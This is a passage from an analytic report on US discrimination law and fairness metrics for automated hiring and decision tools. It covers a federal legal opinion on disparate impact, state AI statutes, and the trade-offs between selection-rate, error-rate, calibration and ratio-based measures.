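The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, held a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was race discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a suit. The Office takes the case to show that even an unfounded fear of liability can lead an employer to discriminate.

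To avoid this, the Office reads Title VII as a way of detecting hidden intent. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Office would make each step of the Title VII test correspondingly harder for claimants:

| Step | Under the Uniform Guidelines | Under the June opinion |
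|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The employer calculates selection rates and, if the overall process has an adverse impact, looks for the component responsible | The claimant must identify the practice and plausibly allege that it caused the gap, then prove it |
| Business justification | The employer validates the procedure with a documented study | The practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and tests are presumed to be job-related |
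| Alternative | The employer looks for suitable alternatives as part of the validity study | The claimant must prove that an alternative works as well and costs no more |

The Office also objects to how much evidence the Guidelines require. It counts 34 items of "essential" documentation for a study showing that a test predicts performance, 19 for showing that a test samples the work, and 25 for showing that it measures a relevant trait. The complaint is fair, because a small employer that buys a screening tool may have neither enough staff nor enough hires to conduct such a study.

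Under the Office's reading, the employer with the hiring tool would probably win without a study if it could give a plausible reason why the tool's criteria matter for the job. The rejected applicant would have to find a better tool and prove that it was equally accurate and no more costly, probably without seeing the employer's tool. If the evidence on cost or accuracy was reasonably debatable, the applicant would lose.

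The opinion could also discourage bias detection. The Office states that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. A developer might test two versions of a model, find them equally accurate and choose the one with the smaller gap between racial groups. On a broad reading, that choice discriminates against the group that did better under the other version. But the Office's third step asks claimants to find an alternative with less disparate impact, which requires comparing results by group. The Office also accepts statistics as evidence of intent. It would therefore be hard to treat measuring bias as unlawful, though a cautious company may still worry about acting on the results.

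### The case against the opinion

Former EEOC chair Burrows defended disparate impact in September 2026, arguing that the Civil Rights Act's test for any screening device is whether it "actually measure[s] what the job requires". The protection covers qualified workers of all backgrounds. Burrows also considers existing civil rights law one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring until Congress passes new laws.

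On this account, Title VII does not require equal numbers. An employer may keep a valid tool despite a gap in results between groups, unless someone produces an alternative that works as well with a smaller gap. The 1991 amendments also ban employers from equalising results by adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race. These points weaken the Office's claim that the traditional test is a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate".

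They do not remove the incentive that worries the Office. Some employers will quietly change who gets through if that costs less than validating a tool. Knowing how many would take data, but the Office cites only court decisions and legal commentary. *Ricci* shows that this can happen, but also that employers who do it can already be held liable under Title VII.

*Ricci* also helps a developer who compares two models. The Supreme Court wrote that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven erred by discarding the results after candidates had taken the exam. Choosing between models before anyone has applied looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results, although the Court has not decided how this distinction applies to software.

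The history of Title VII is the Office's biggest difficulty. The Office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation as presumptively job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down two very similar requirements in *Griggs*, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that those findings were controversial, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a good reason to suspect the company's motives, but the Court based its decision on the consequences of the requirements, "not simply the motivation".

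In the 1991 Act, Congress restored the employer's duty to justify a practice, which *Wards Cove* had weakened. The Act's stated purposes include codifying the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. For the third step, the Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. The Office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be as good as the challenged practice on cost. The Office could respond that the rule's wording comes from a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part of it.

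Courts might still accept the Office's conclusion. The Supreme Court has left open whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. In 2015 it warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions", and *Callais* suggests that the current justices are willing to reinterpret an old civil rights statute. But the traditional reading seems considerably stronger based on what Congress enacted in 1991.

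### What private claimants can still do

When it released the opinion, the Justice Department said that businesses could use hiring practices related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because the results differ between groups. That assurance does not bind courts or private claimants. The National Law Review points out that withdrawing the Guidelines removes neither the claim nor the employer's defence, because both are in the statute. But the withdrawal does remove the accepted method of proving the defence, so employers may face the same liability with less certainty about how to avoid it.

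The leading private case over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 the judge rejected Workday's argument that it was not liable because it only supplied software to employers. She held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated applicant screening to it. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

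This ruling matters because vendors, who may see millions of applicants, are often better able to test a tool than employers, who see only their own. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

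The older applicants' claims fall under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left aside because age does not receive the same constitutional protection as race. The June opinion therefore does not cover the largest part of the leading AI hiring case. But an employer can defend against an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that the statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims, though those decisions do not bind courts in California.

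The Americans with Disabilities Act has its own rule, which does not depend on *Griggs*. It prohibits selection criteria that screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. A plaintiff does not have to show a gap between groups, so the rule suits cases where too few disabled people have applied for statistics to be useful.

Outside employment, disparate-impact claims have the firmest legal support in housing. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and no agency can reverse that by changing its regulations. Tenants can use the Act against screening software, as the applicants in the SafeRent case did. The Act also covers mortgages, so private plaintiffs can still sue home lenders despite the change to Regulation B. The Court limited these claims by requiring claimants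 to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity and by giving defendants room to explain the valid interest their policy serves.

Private suits are still a poor substitute for public enforcement. Mobley could point to years of rejections from many employers, but most applicants have one rejection and no way to compare it with anyone else's. The EEOC, by contrast, can open an investigation without a complaint and demand an employer's records.

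### What the states require

Colorado passed the most ambitious state law, then replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 statute, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Deployers would also have had to maintain a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment for each system, review each system for discrimination at least once a year, and report any they found to the state's attorney general.

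Such a review is hard to carry out without comparing results by group, so the statute nearly required a test. It did not specify which results to compare or how large a gap was acceptable. Following a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's, would have helped a company defend itself, but NIST's framework does not set a limit on disparity either. Only rules and court cases would have defined "reasonable care" more precisely.

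Industry objected to the cost and vagueness of these duties. The federal government later opposed the statute too, singling it out in a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws and claiming that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal impacts. The legislature had already postponed the start date from February to June 2026. In May 2026 it passed SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027.

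The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, and relies mainly on disclosure and individual remedies. Developers must give deployers documentation about their systems, and deployers must tell people when they use automated technology in important decisions. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

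These rights could help a person whose file contains a mistake, but they are badly suited to finding a disparity between groups. A rejected applicant from group B might learn that the hiring tool gave them a low score because of a career break, but the explanation would not reveal that the tool advances group B at three-quarters of group A's rate. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, so the disparity could be unlawful, but the new statute does not require anyone to look for it.

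California's Civil Rights Council did not require employers to test their tools, but under rules that took effect in October 2025, a court can consider an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, if someone sues. The court can look at how good and recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. The rules also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which gives claimants something to examine.

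The California rules do not specify how much disparity an automated system may produce. However, the state's general regulations on employee selection had already adopted the federal Uniform Guidelines by reference. The four-fifths rule may therefore remain in effect in California after the federal agencies have repealed it.

State laws in Illinois and New Jersey also cover discriminatory effects. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of" subjecting workers to discrimination because of a protected characteristic. It also bans the use of ZIP codes as a proxy for such characteristics and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for recruitment, promotion and similar decisions. New Jersey adopted its rules on disparate impact in December 2025, the same month the Justice Department abandoned the doctrine under Title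 VI. New Jersey's rules cover automated tools and apply to housing, lending and public services as well as employment.

By contrast, Texas's AI statute, also in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the statute, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. The statute also gives companies a reason to test their systems, because a company that discovers a violation through its own testing may have a defence. Texas employers still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII and the state's older employment law.

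| Law | What makes a biased result unlawful | Is testing required? | Metric or tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (replaced) | Failure to use reasonable care | Yearly review, with no prescribed test | Neither |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Existing discrimination law | No | Neither |
| California civil rights rules | Intent or unjustified impact | No, but testing or its absence counts as evidence | None specific to automated systems; general rules adopted the Guidelines |
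| Illinois HB 3773 | Discriminatory effect | No | Neither |
| New Jersey disparate impact rules | Intent or unjustified impact | No | No fixed tolerance |
| Texas AI statute | Intent | No, but it can support a defence | Neither |

Some narrower uses have more specific rules. New York City requires bias audits of certain hiring tools and specifies a metric, but doesn't set a score the tools must meet. Colorado's insurance regulator has drafted a test for life insurers that includes numerical thresholds.

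The National Law Review expects the strictest jurisdiction's rules to set the practical minimum for employers that operate in several states. It also recommends that employers analyse their data through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege keeps the results confidential. But under California's rules, an employer that wants credit for testing will generally have to disclose what it found, including any disparity it failed to correct.

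## Which quantity should a fairness standard measure?

A fairness metric is a formula that turns a system's results for different groups into a number. The hiring tool from the earlier example treats groups A and B equally by one common metric and unequally by three others, so the metric a standard names largely determines which systems pass. When a larger share of one group is qualified, even a better-engineered tool usually cannot treat the groups equally by all of these metrics.

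### Four measures of the same tool

All four metrics use the counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN) from the first table.

| Metric | Formula | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | What share of the group gets through? | 240/800 = 30% | 90/400 = 22.5% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of its qualified applicants gets through? | 200/400 = 50% | 75/160 = 46.9% |
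| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of its unqualified applicants gets through? | 40/400 = 10% | 15/240 = 6.25% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of those who get through is qualified? | 200/240 = 83.3% | 75/90 = 83.3% |

Researchers call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity. The tool fails this test, with an impact ratio of 0.75. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates, and equalised odds means that the false positive rates are equal too. Predictive parity means equal precision, and it is the only one of these tests that the tool passes.

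As Grazioso and colleagues point out, precision reflects the decision-maker's interests. The employer wants to know how far to trust the tool's recommendations, and can trust them equally for both groups. Applicants care more about their chances of being recommended, which are higher in group A for qualified and unqualified applicants alike.

A fairness standard needs to name the harmful error for each use, because a false positive means different things in different systems. A standard that required equal false positive rates everywhere would equalize how often innocent people are flagged in fraud detection, but in hiring it would equalize how often unqualified applicants are selected.

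A fairness standard also needs to include its formulas. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies publish a standard set of fairness metrics, but it defines equalised odds as equal true positive and false negative rates, instead of equal true positive and false positive rates. The true positive and false negative rates always add up to 100%, so equalising one equalises the other. A tool could meet that definition while accepting 10% of one group's unqualified applicants and 60% of another's.

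### Why the measures conflict

The conflict arises because the two groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the quality the system is meant to detect. Here that quality is being qualified, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 40% in group B.

Call the base rate p, the true positive rate TPR and the precision PPV (for "positive predictive value"). In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the tool advances TPR × pN of them. Each of these true positives brings (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives with it. At a precision of 83.3%, that is one for every five. Dividing the false positives by the group's (1 − p)N unqualified members gives the false positive rate (FPR):

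FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. For group B it is 0.667 × 0.2 × 0.469, or 6.25%. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to show that if two groups have equal precision but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. The exceptions are a tool that never advances an unqualified person and one that never advances a qualified person.

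Suppose the developer could choose the tool's results for group B freely:

| Results for group B | Advanced (qualified) | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 90 (75) | 22.5% | 46.9% | 6.25% | 83.3% |
| Match on true positive rate and precision | 96 (80) | 24% | 50% | 6.7% | 83.3% |
| Match on both error rates | 104 (80) | 26% | 50% | 10% | 76.9% |
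| Match on selection rate and precision | 120 (100) | 30% | 62.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| *Group A, for comparison* | 240 (200) | 30% | 50% | 10% | 83.3% |

Each of the three changes matches group A on two measures but not on the other two. Once the developer has set two of the numbers, the base rate determines the rest.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that produce probabilities. The first of its three conditions is calibration, which requires that in each group, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% turn out to have the predicted outcome. The other two require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base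 rates. The proof applies to scores produced by any method, including a loan officer's estimates.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of metrics can certify a system as fair. This is less damaging for regulators than it sounds, because the proof treats any remaining difference between the groups' data as a potential violation, and discrimination law does not require groups to be identical. But the theorem is a good reason not to accept a list of passed tests as proof that a system is lawful.

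### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 and above as high risk, according to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

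Both were right. Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. Precision was about equal at ProPublica's cut-off, but the error rates differed both there and at the higher cut-off some critics preferred. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, the equation gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, even if precision and true positive rates are identical.

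The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence. If the label adds a year, every ten percentage points of that gap add more than a month to the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants who would not have reoffended. The base rates are also suspect because they count only rearrests.

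### How closely the measures can agree

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few regulators would demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and precision to differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected characteristic, using real data on exams, loans, diabetes and American households. In 29 of them, at least one selection of people met all three conditions.

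The size of the base-rate gap mattered, and so did how close the rates were to 50%. In a task predicting German exam results, the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, and no selection worked. A task about commuting times had a slightly larger gap between racial groups, but the rates were closer to 50% and many selections worked. Combining characteristics such as race and sex generally widens the gaps and leaves fewer solutions.

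These results show that suitable selections exist, but they don't show that a developer can train a model to find them. They also don't cover selection rates. The hiring tool already meets the five-point margin, with gaps of 3.1 points in true positive rates (and so in false negative rates), 3.75 in false positive rates and none in precision, but its impact ratio is only 0.75. Even if true positive rates and precision both matched exactly, the ratio would rise only to 0.80, which is group B's base rate divided by group A's. Anyone who considers that gap in selection rates unacceptable has to measure selection rates directly.

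Success on one metric also does not predict success on another. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested methods that adjust a trained model's decisions. For one model on student data, targeting the gap in error rates reduced it by 64%, but targeting the gap in selection rates reduced that gap by only 9%. For another model on medical data, the reductions were 12% for the error-rate gap and 81% for the selection-rate gap.

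### Comparing like with like

A gap in selection rates may have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in experience. Conditional metrics test such explanations by comparing people who share the relevant characteristic. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes one such metric, conditional demographic disparity, as standard statistical evidence in EU discrimination cases.

The metric compares a protected group's share of rejected applicants (D) with its share of successful applicants (A), counting only applicants who have some characteristic R. There is a disparity if D is greater than A. When the hiring tool's applicants are all counted, regardless of any characteristic, group B makes up 35.6% of those rejected and 27.3% of those who succeed. Among qualified applicants, the figures are 29.8% and 27.3%, so most of the disparity disappears.

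EU judges have sometimes used a cruder test, asking whether the protected group forms a majority of those who lose out. This works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees adopts a rule that harms all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. The rule would pass the test because Black employees make up only half of those harmed.

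The classic case for conditioning comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men who applied and 35% of women. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In public figures for six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. After adjusting for department, they made up 40% of those rejected and 42% of those admitted.

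If discrimination influenced where women applied or how many places the university offered in each department, adjusting for department would hide it. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem included-variable bias and illustrates it with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. Comparing only applicants with diplomas would have reduced the measured racial gap, even though the diploma requirement caused that gap.

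Leaving out a relevant characteristic can cause the opposite error, making a legitimate difference look like discrimination. Jung and colleagues therefore use all the available information to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that matters, then compare decisions about people with the same estimated risk. In data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, this approach revealed substantially larger racial disparities in weapon searches than a standard analysis that controlled for everything in the data.

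The method works only if the outcome is a fair measure of what matters, which medical costs were not in the American hospital algorithm. *BaBE* (2023) notes more generally that the variable used to explain a disparity may itself depend on group membership.

An organisation that chooses its own conditions can choose ones that make its disparity disappear. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns of such gaming and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or law officers. A standard could at least require organisations to report the unconditional disparity alongside any conditional one, so that outsiders can see how much the conditions change the figure.

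### Scores and rankings

Many systems produce a score and leave the decision to a person. Calibration is then useful, because a doctor or judge who reads "70%" needs it to mean the same for everyone. But calibration alone is a weak safeguard. A system could give every applicant in group A a score of 50% and every applicant in group B 40%, and still be perfectly calibrated for both groups. An employer with a cut-off of 45% would then interview all of group A and nobody from group B.

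Recruitment software often produces a ranked list instead. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that metrics designed for yes-or-no decisions fit such lists imperfectly, because recruiters pay most attention to the top. *hyperFA*IR* (2025) describes four kinds of ranking metric:

- Prefix metrics check each group's share of the top five, top ten and so on.
- Exposure metrics give each position a weight for the attention it receives, then compare the groups' totals.
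- Pairwise metrics compare how the system treats pairs of candidates.
- Probabilistic metrics compare the list with what a specified random process would produce.

Suppose a shortlist of ten contains five people from each group, with group A in the top five places. A test of the whole list would find equal numbers. If attention falls in proportion to 1/rank, however, group B receives only 28% as much exposure as group A. Under another widely used discount, 1/log₂(rank + 1), attention falls more slowly and the figure is 54%. A standard for rankings would have to specify the discount, ideally using evidence of how far down the list recruiters read.

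### More than two groups or outcomes

Five groups make ten pairs to compare, so a common approach is to report the largest gap between any two. Grazioso and colleagues extend this to systems with more than two possible outcomes, such as credit tiers or levels of medical urgency. They calculate each metric for every outcome and every pair of groups, then report the worst case. They also treat people who share a combination of characteristics, such as Black women, as a separate group.

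When a system has more than two outcomes, auditors usually merge them into two. To test the effect, Grazioso and colleagues trained a model to sort people in US census data into three categories of income and education. The largest gap between men and women was 32 percentage points. When they tested one category against the other two combined, the gap was 5, 32 or 27 points, depending on the category. Across their experiments, merging usually made disparities look smaller, by as much as 40 points.

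For selection rates, an auditor can find the worst-case gap by testing each outcome in turn, because that gap is by definition the largest of the gaps for individual outcomes. Testing only one outcome could miss it. For error rates, merging outcomes loses more information. If a hospital system underestimates an urgent case, it matters whether the system classifies the patient as semi-urgent or sends them home.

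Checking race and sex separately can miss disparities for combinations of the two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A system that selects all the Black men and white women, and nobody else, selects half of each race and half of each sex but rejects every Black woman. Milder versions occur in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for correcting bias often satisfy limits on disparities for each characteristic while leaving substantial disparities for combinations of characteristics.

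An auditor cannot demand parity for every conceivable subgroup, because the people an imperfect system misjudges are themselves a subgroup, and the system is always unfair to them. Someone therefore has to define the relevant combinations of attributes in advance. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching a large family of subgroups for violations is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods could do the search on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

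Small groups also make the worst case unreliable. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, one model trained on COMPAS data had an error-rate gap of 1.0, the maximum possible. Without the smallest groups, which together contained eight of the 1,235 people in the test, the gap was about 0.3. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting each subgroup's disparity by the subgroup's size, but then a system can treat a very small group badly without much effect on the result. It seems better to report the small groups separately and say how uncertain their figures are.

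Averages across jobs can also mislead. A tool that favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs could appear neutral overall. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system developed with a European job platform that has more than 10 million candidates. The paper recommends keeping different kinds of average separate so that opposite biases do not cancel out.

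### Matching the measure to the use

The best metric depends on which mistake causes the harm and whether anyone can observe that mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. In a decision to detain someone, false positives matter most, because each one means holding a person who would not have offended. In a screening test that leads to a second look, false negatives may be worse, because they leave problems undetected. For a risk score that a doctor interprets, calibration matters most. Bell and colleagues likewise suggest measuring false negative rates for systems that offer help, such as tutoring, because the main risk is overlooking someone who needs it.

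Measuring error rates requires knowing which decisions were correct, both for the people accepted and for those rejected. Weather forecasts and some medical predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. But lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, and employers have much the same problem with rejected applicants. He and colleagues found that a monitoring system needs an explicit rule for who counts as qualified before it can measure equal opportunity. If that rule uses past hiring decisions, a hiring system can score perfectly by repeating past discrimination.

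Precision is easier to observe because it concerns only the people who were selected, but it can mislead. Jung and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Its white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and its Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The bank applies the same rule to everyone, but 99% of its Black borrowers repay and only 95% of its white borrowers do, so it appears to hold Black applicants to a stricter standard.

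Selection rates can be measured without knowing who was truly qualified, so they suit cases where the labels are missing or suspect. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates an appropriate standard for employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. But a perfectly accurate tool will fail this standard if the groups' true base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a proof that equal selection rates then force a large error on at least one group, though how large depends on the gap between the base rates. With base rates of 50% and 40%, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least ten percentage points, and the hiring tool's already add up to 55.

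| Use | Harmful mistake | Metric to start with | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention before trial | Holding someone who would not have offended | False positive rate | Arrest records are a poor measure of offending, and detained people have no chance to prove the prediction wrong |
| Tutoring or extra medical care | Missing someone who needs help | False negative rate | Records may understate some groups' needs |
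| Risk score for a doctor | Misreading what a score means | Calibration | Crude group averages can pass |
| Hiring | Rejecting someone who could do the job | Selection rate, then a conditional comparison | The condition may itself be biased |
| Lending | Refusing someone who would repay | Selection rate, with repayment data as a check | Nobody observes repayment by people refused a loan |

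## What makes a fairness metric interpretable and adjustable?

A fairness metric is interpretable if the people who must act on it can explain its results in ordinary words. It is adjustable if someone can change its settings, such as the groups it compares or the gap it tolerates, to suit a particular use. A compliance standard needs both qualities, but they conflict somewhat, because a company that controls the settings can use them to make its system look fair.

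A judge has to know what disadvantage a fairness metric describes, and an inspector who oversees many companies has to compare the metric between systems. A manager has to trace a bad result to something that can be changed, such as a cut-off or the weight a model gives to career breaks. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, examined eight tools that build models automatically. Part of the study simulated how HR staff without technical training would use them. Most of the tools reported a final figure without explaining what caused the disparity, and few let users meaningfully adjust the fairness settings.

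An interpretable metric is different from an interpretable model. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its reasoning, as with a table that awards points for each qualification. A neural network may be too complex for anyone to follow, but anyone can count how many people from each group it advances. A company could also assess a simple points table with a formula that only a statistician understands. EU law gives individuals some access to the reasoning behind automated decisions. Grazioso and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. That explanation helps a person contest their own result, but it does not show whether outcomes differ between groups.

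### Ratios, differences and counts

A gap between two rates can look serious or trivial depending on how we compare them, as the figures in *Seymour-Smith* showed. The hiring tool advances 30% of group A and 22.5% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But it rejects 70% of group A and 77.5% of group B, a ratio of 0.90, which would pass.

The effect is larger when the outcome is rare. Suppose a tool flags 1% of one group and 2% of another for suspected benefit fraud. People in the second group are twice as likely to face an investigation, but the ratio between the two groups' shares of people not flagged is 0.99. The table adds two employers from Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. Each ratio divides the lower figure by the higher.

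| | Favourable outcome | Ratio of favourable rates | Ratio of unfavourable rates | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 30% and 22.5% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 7.5 points | 0.68 |
| Fraud tool | 99% and 98% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 point | 0.49 |
| Selective employer | 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.5 points | 0.75 |
| Lenient employer | 90% and 73% | 0.81 | 0.37 | 17 points | 0.30 |

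Under the four-fifths rule, the selective employer fails and the lenient one passes, even though the lenient employer rejects the second group 2.7 times as often as the first. The selective employer's practice affects far fewer Black applicants, and Raghavan and Kim doubt that this employer is the greater threat to equal opportunity.

The verdict changes because a ratio depends on the size of the rates as well as the gap between them. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) shows that one minus the ratio equals the difference divided by the larger rate. For the hiring tool, the difference is 7.5 points whether we count selections or rejections, but that is 25% of the larger selection rate (30%) and only about 10% of the larger rejection rate (77.5%).

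Differences avoid this reversal, but they make large disparities in rare outcomes look small. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend ratios unless an application gives a specific reason to use differences. They point out that a limit on the ratio also limits the difference. If one rate must be at least 80% of the other, for example, the two can never be more than 20 points apart. A limit on the difference does not limit the ratio in the same way. Yeh and colleagues also asked five sets of researchers why their work had used differences, and all five said that earlier papers had done so.

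The choice between a ratio and a difference matters more for some metrics than others. Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million random models for each of several tests on two datasets. Ratios and differences in overall accuracy nearly always agreed, but the same difference in false positive or false negative rates could correspond to very different ratios.

Researchers disagree about whether to use ratios. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) advises against them because they are harder to interpret correctly and easily mislead. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) defends them, partly because a threshold set for one application can be reused in another. The two employers in the table give good reason to doubt this, since the same 0.80 threshold treats a selective process more harshly than a lenient one. The case for ratios is strongest once a regulator has specified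 which outcome to count.

The odds ratio compares the number of people selected for each person not selected between two groups, and it shows the same disparity whether we count selections or rejections. But few people think in odds, and a reader who mistook the lenient employer's odds ratio of 0.30 for a ratio of selection rates would conclude that applicants from the second group are selected less than a third as often as those from the first, when they are selected 81% as often.

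Counts of people are the easiest form to understand. If the employer with the hiring tool kept the number of interviews at 330, equal rates would require moving 20 of them from group A to group B. *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* (2023) expresses this as the share of selections that would have to change, which here is about 6%. A count helps an inspector decide which system to investigate first, but it grows with company size, so it is a poor way to compare systems.

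A regulator can combine these forms. The US Uniform Guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) apply the four-fifths rule to selection rates, which settles the choice of outcome. In 2020, the office that oversaw federal contractors added a minimum difference. It would not treat a gap of less than three percentage points as practically significant, according to *A Principled Approach for a New Bias Measure* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2024). The selective employer would pass under that minimum, but if a fraud regulator copied it, so would the tool that flags one group twice as often.

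### Uniform bias

The same team designed a measure called uniform bias to have a plain meaning at every value. Scarone, Viola and colleagues, in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, define it as the percentage by which a group's rate falls short of the rate for everyone:

Uniform bias = 1 − (group's rate / overall rate)

The hiring tool advances 27.5% of all applicants. At that rate group B would get 110 interviews, but it gets 90, so its uniform bias is 20/110, or 18%. Zero means parity, 100% means that nobody in the group succeeds, and a negative value means that the group receives more than its proportional share. In US census data from 1994, about 11% of women earned more than $50,000, compared with 24% of everyone. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) describes women's rate as roughly 55% below what fairness would require. The impact ratio for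 the same data is 0.36, which is harder to explain.

Scarone and colleagues argue that existing measures miss important distinctions. In their example of 1,000 people, 20% of a protected group and 80% of everyone else succeed. The impact ratio is 0.25 whatever the groups' sizes, but uniform bias is 75% if the protected group has five members and 1.5% if it has 995. They see barely any discrimination in the second case and argue that the impact ratio wrongly gives both cases the same score.

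This looks more like a weakness of uniform bias. When 995 of the 1,000 people belong to the protected group, the overall rate is almost entirely that group's own rate, so the measure compares the group mostly with itself. It correctly shows that the group would gain only about three successes if the same total were shared equally. But each of the 995 people still has only a quarter of the other five's chance of success. The same effect appears in one of the team's real datasets, which covers 45,211 bank customers, 60% of them married. Married customers had an impact ratio of 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule, but a uniform bias of only 13%.

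Some of the disagreements the paper finds between measures come from their different tolerances. In one example, 8.2% of the protected group and 10.2% of the others succeed. The impact ratio just passes at 0.80, while uniform bias fails at 18%. The two shortfalls are nearly the same, but the four-fifths rule allows a shortfall of 20%, while the paper assumes that uniform bias should stay below 10%.

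Uniform bias also changes with the choice of outcome. In the COMPAS data, non-white defendants received high-risk scores 18% more often than defendants overall, but low-risk scores only 6% less often. A standard based on uniform bias would still have to specify which outcome to count.

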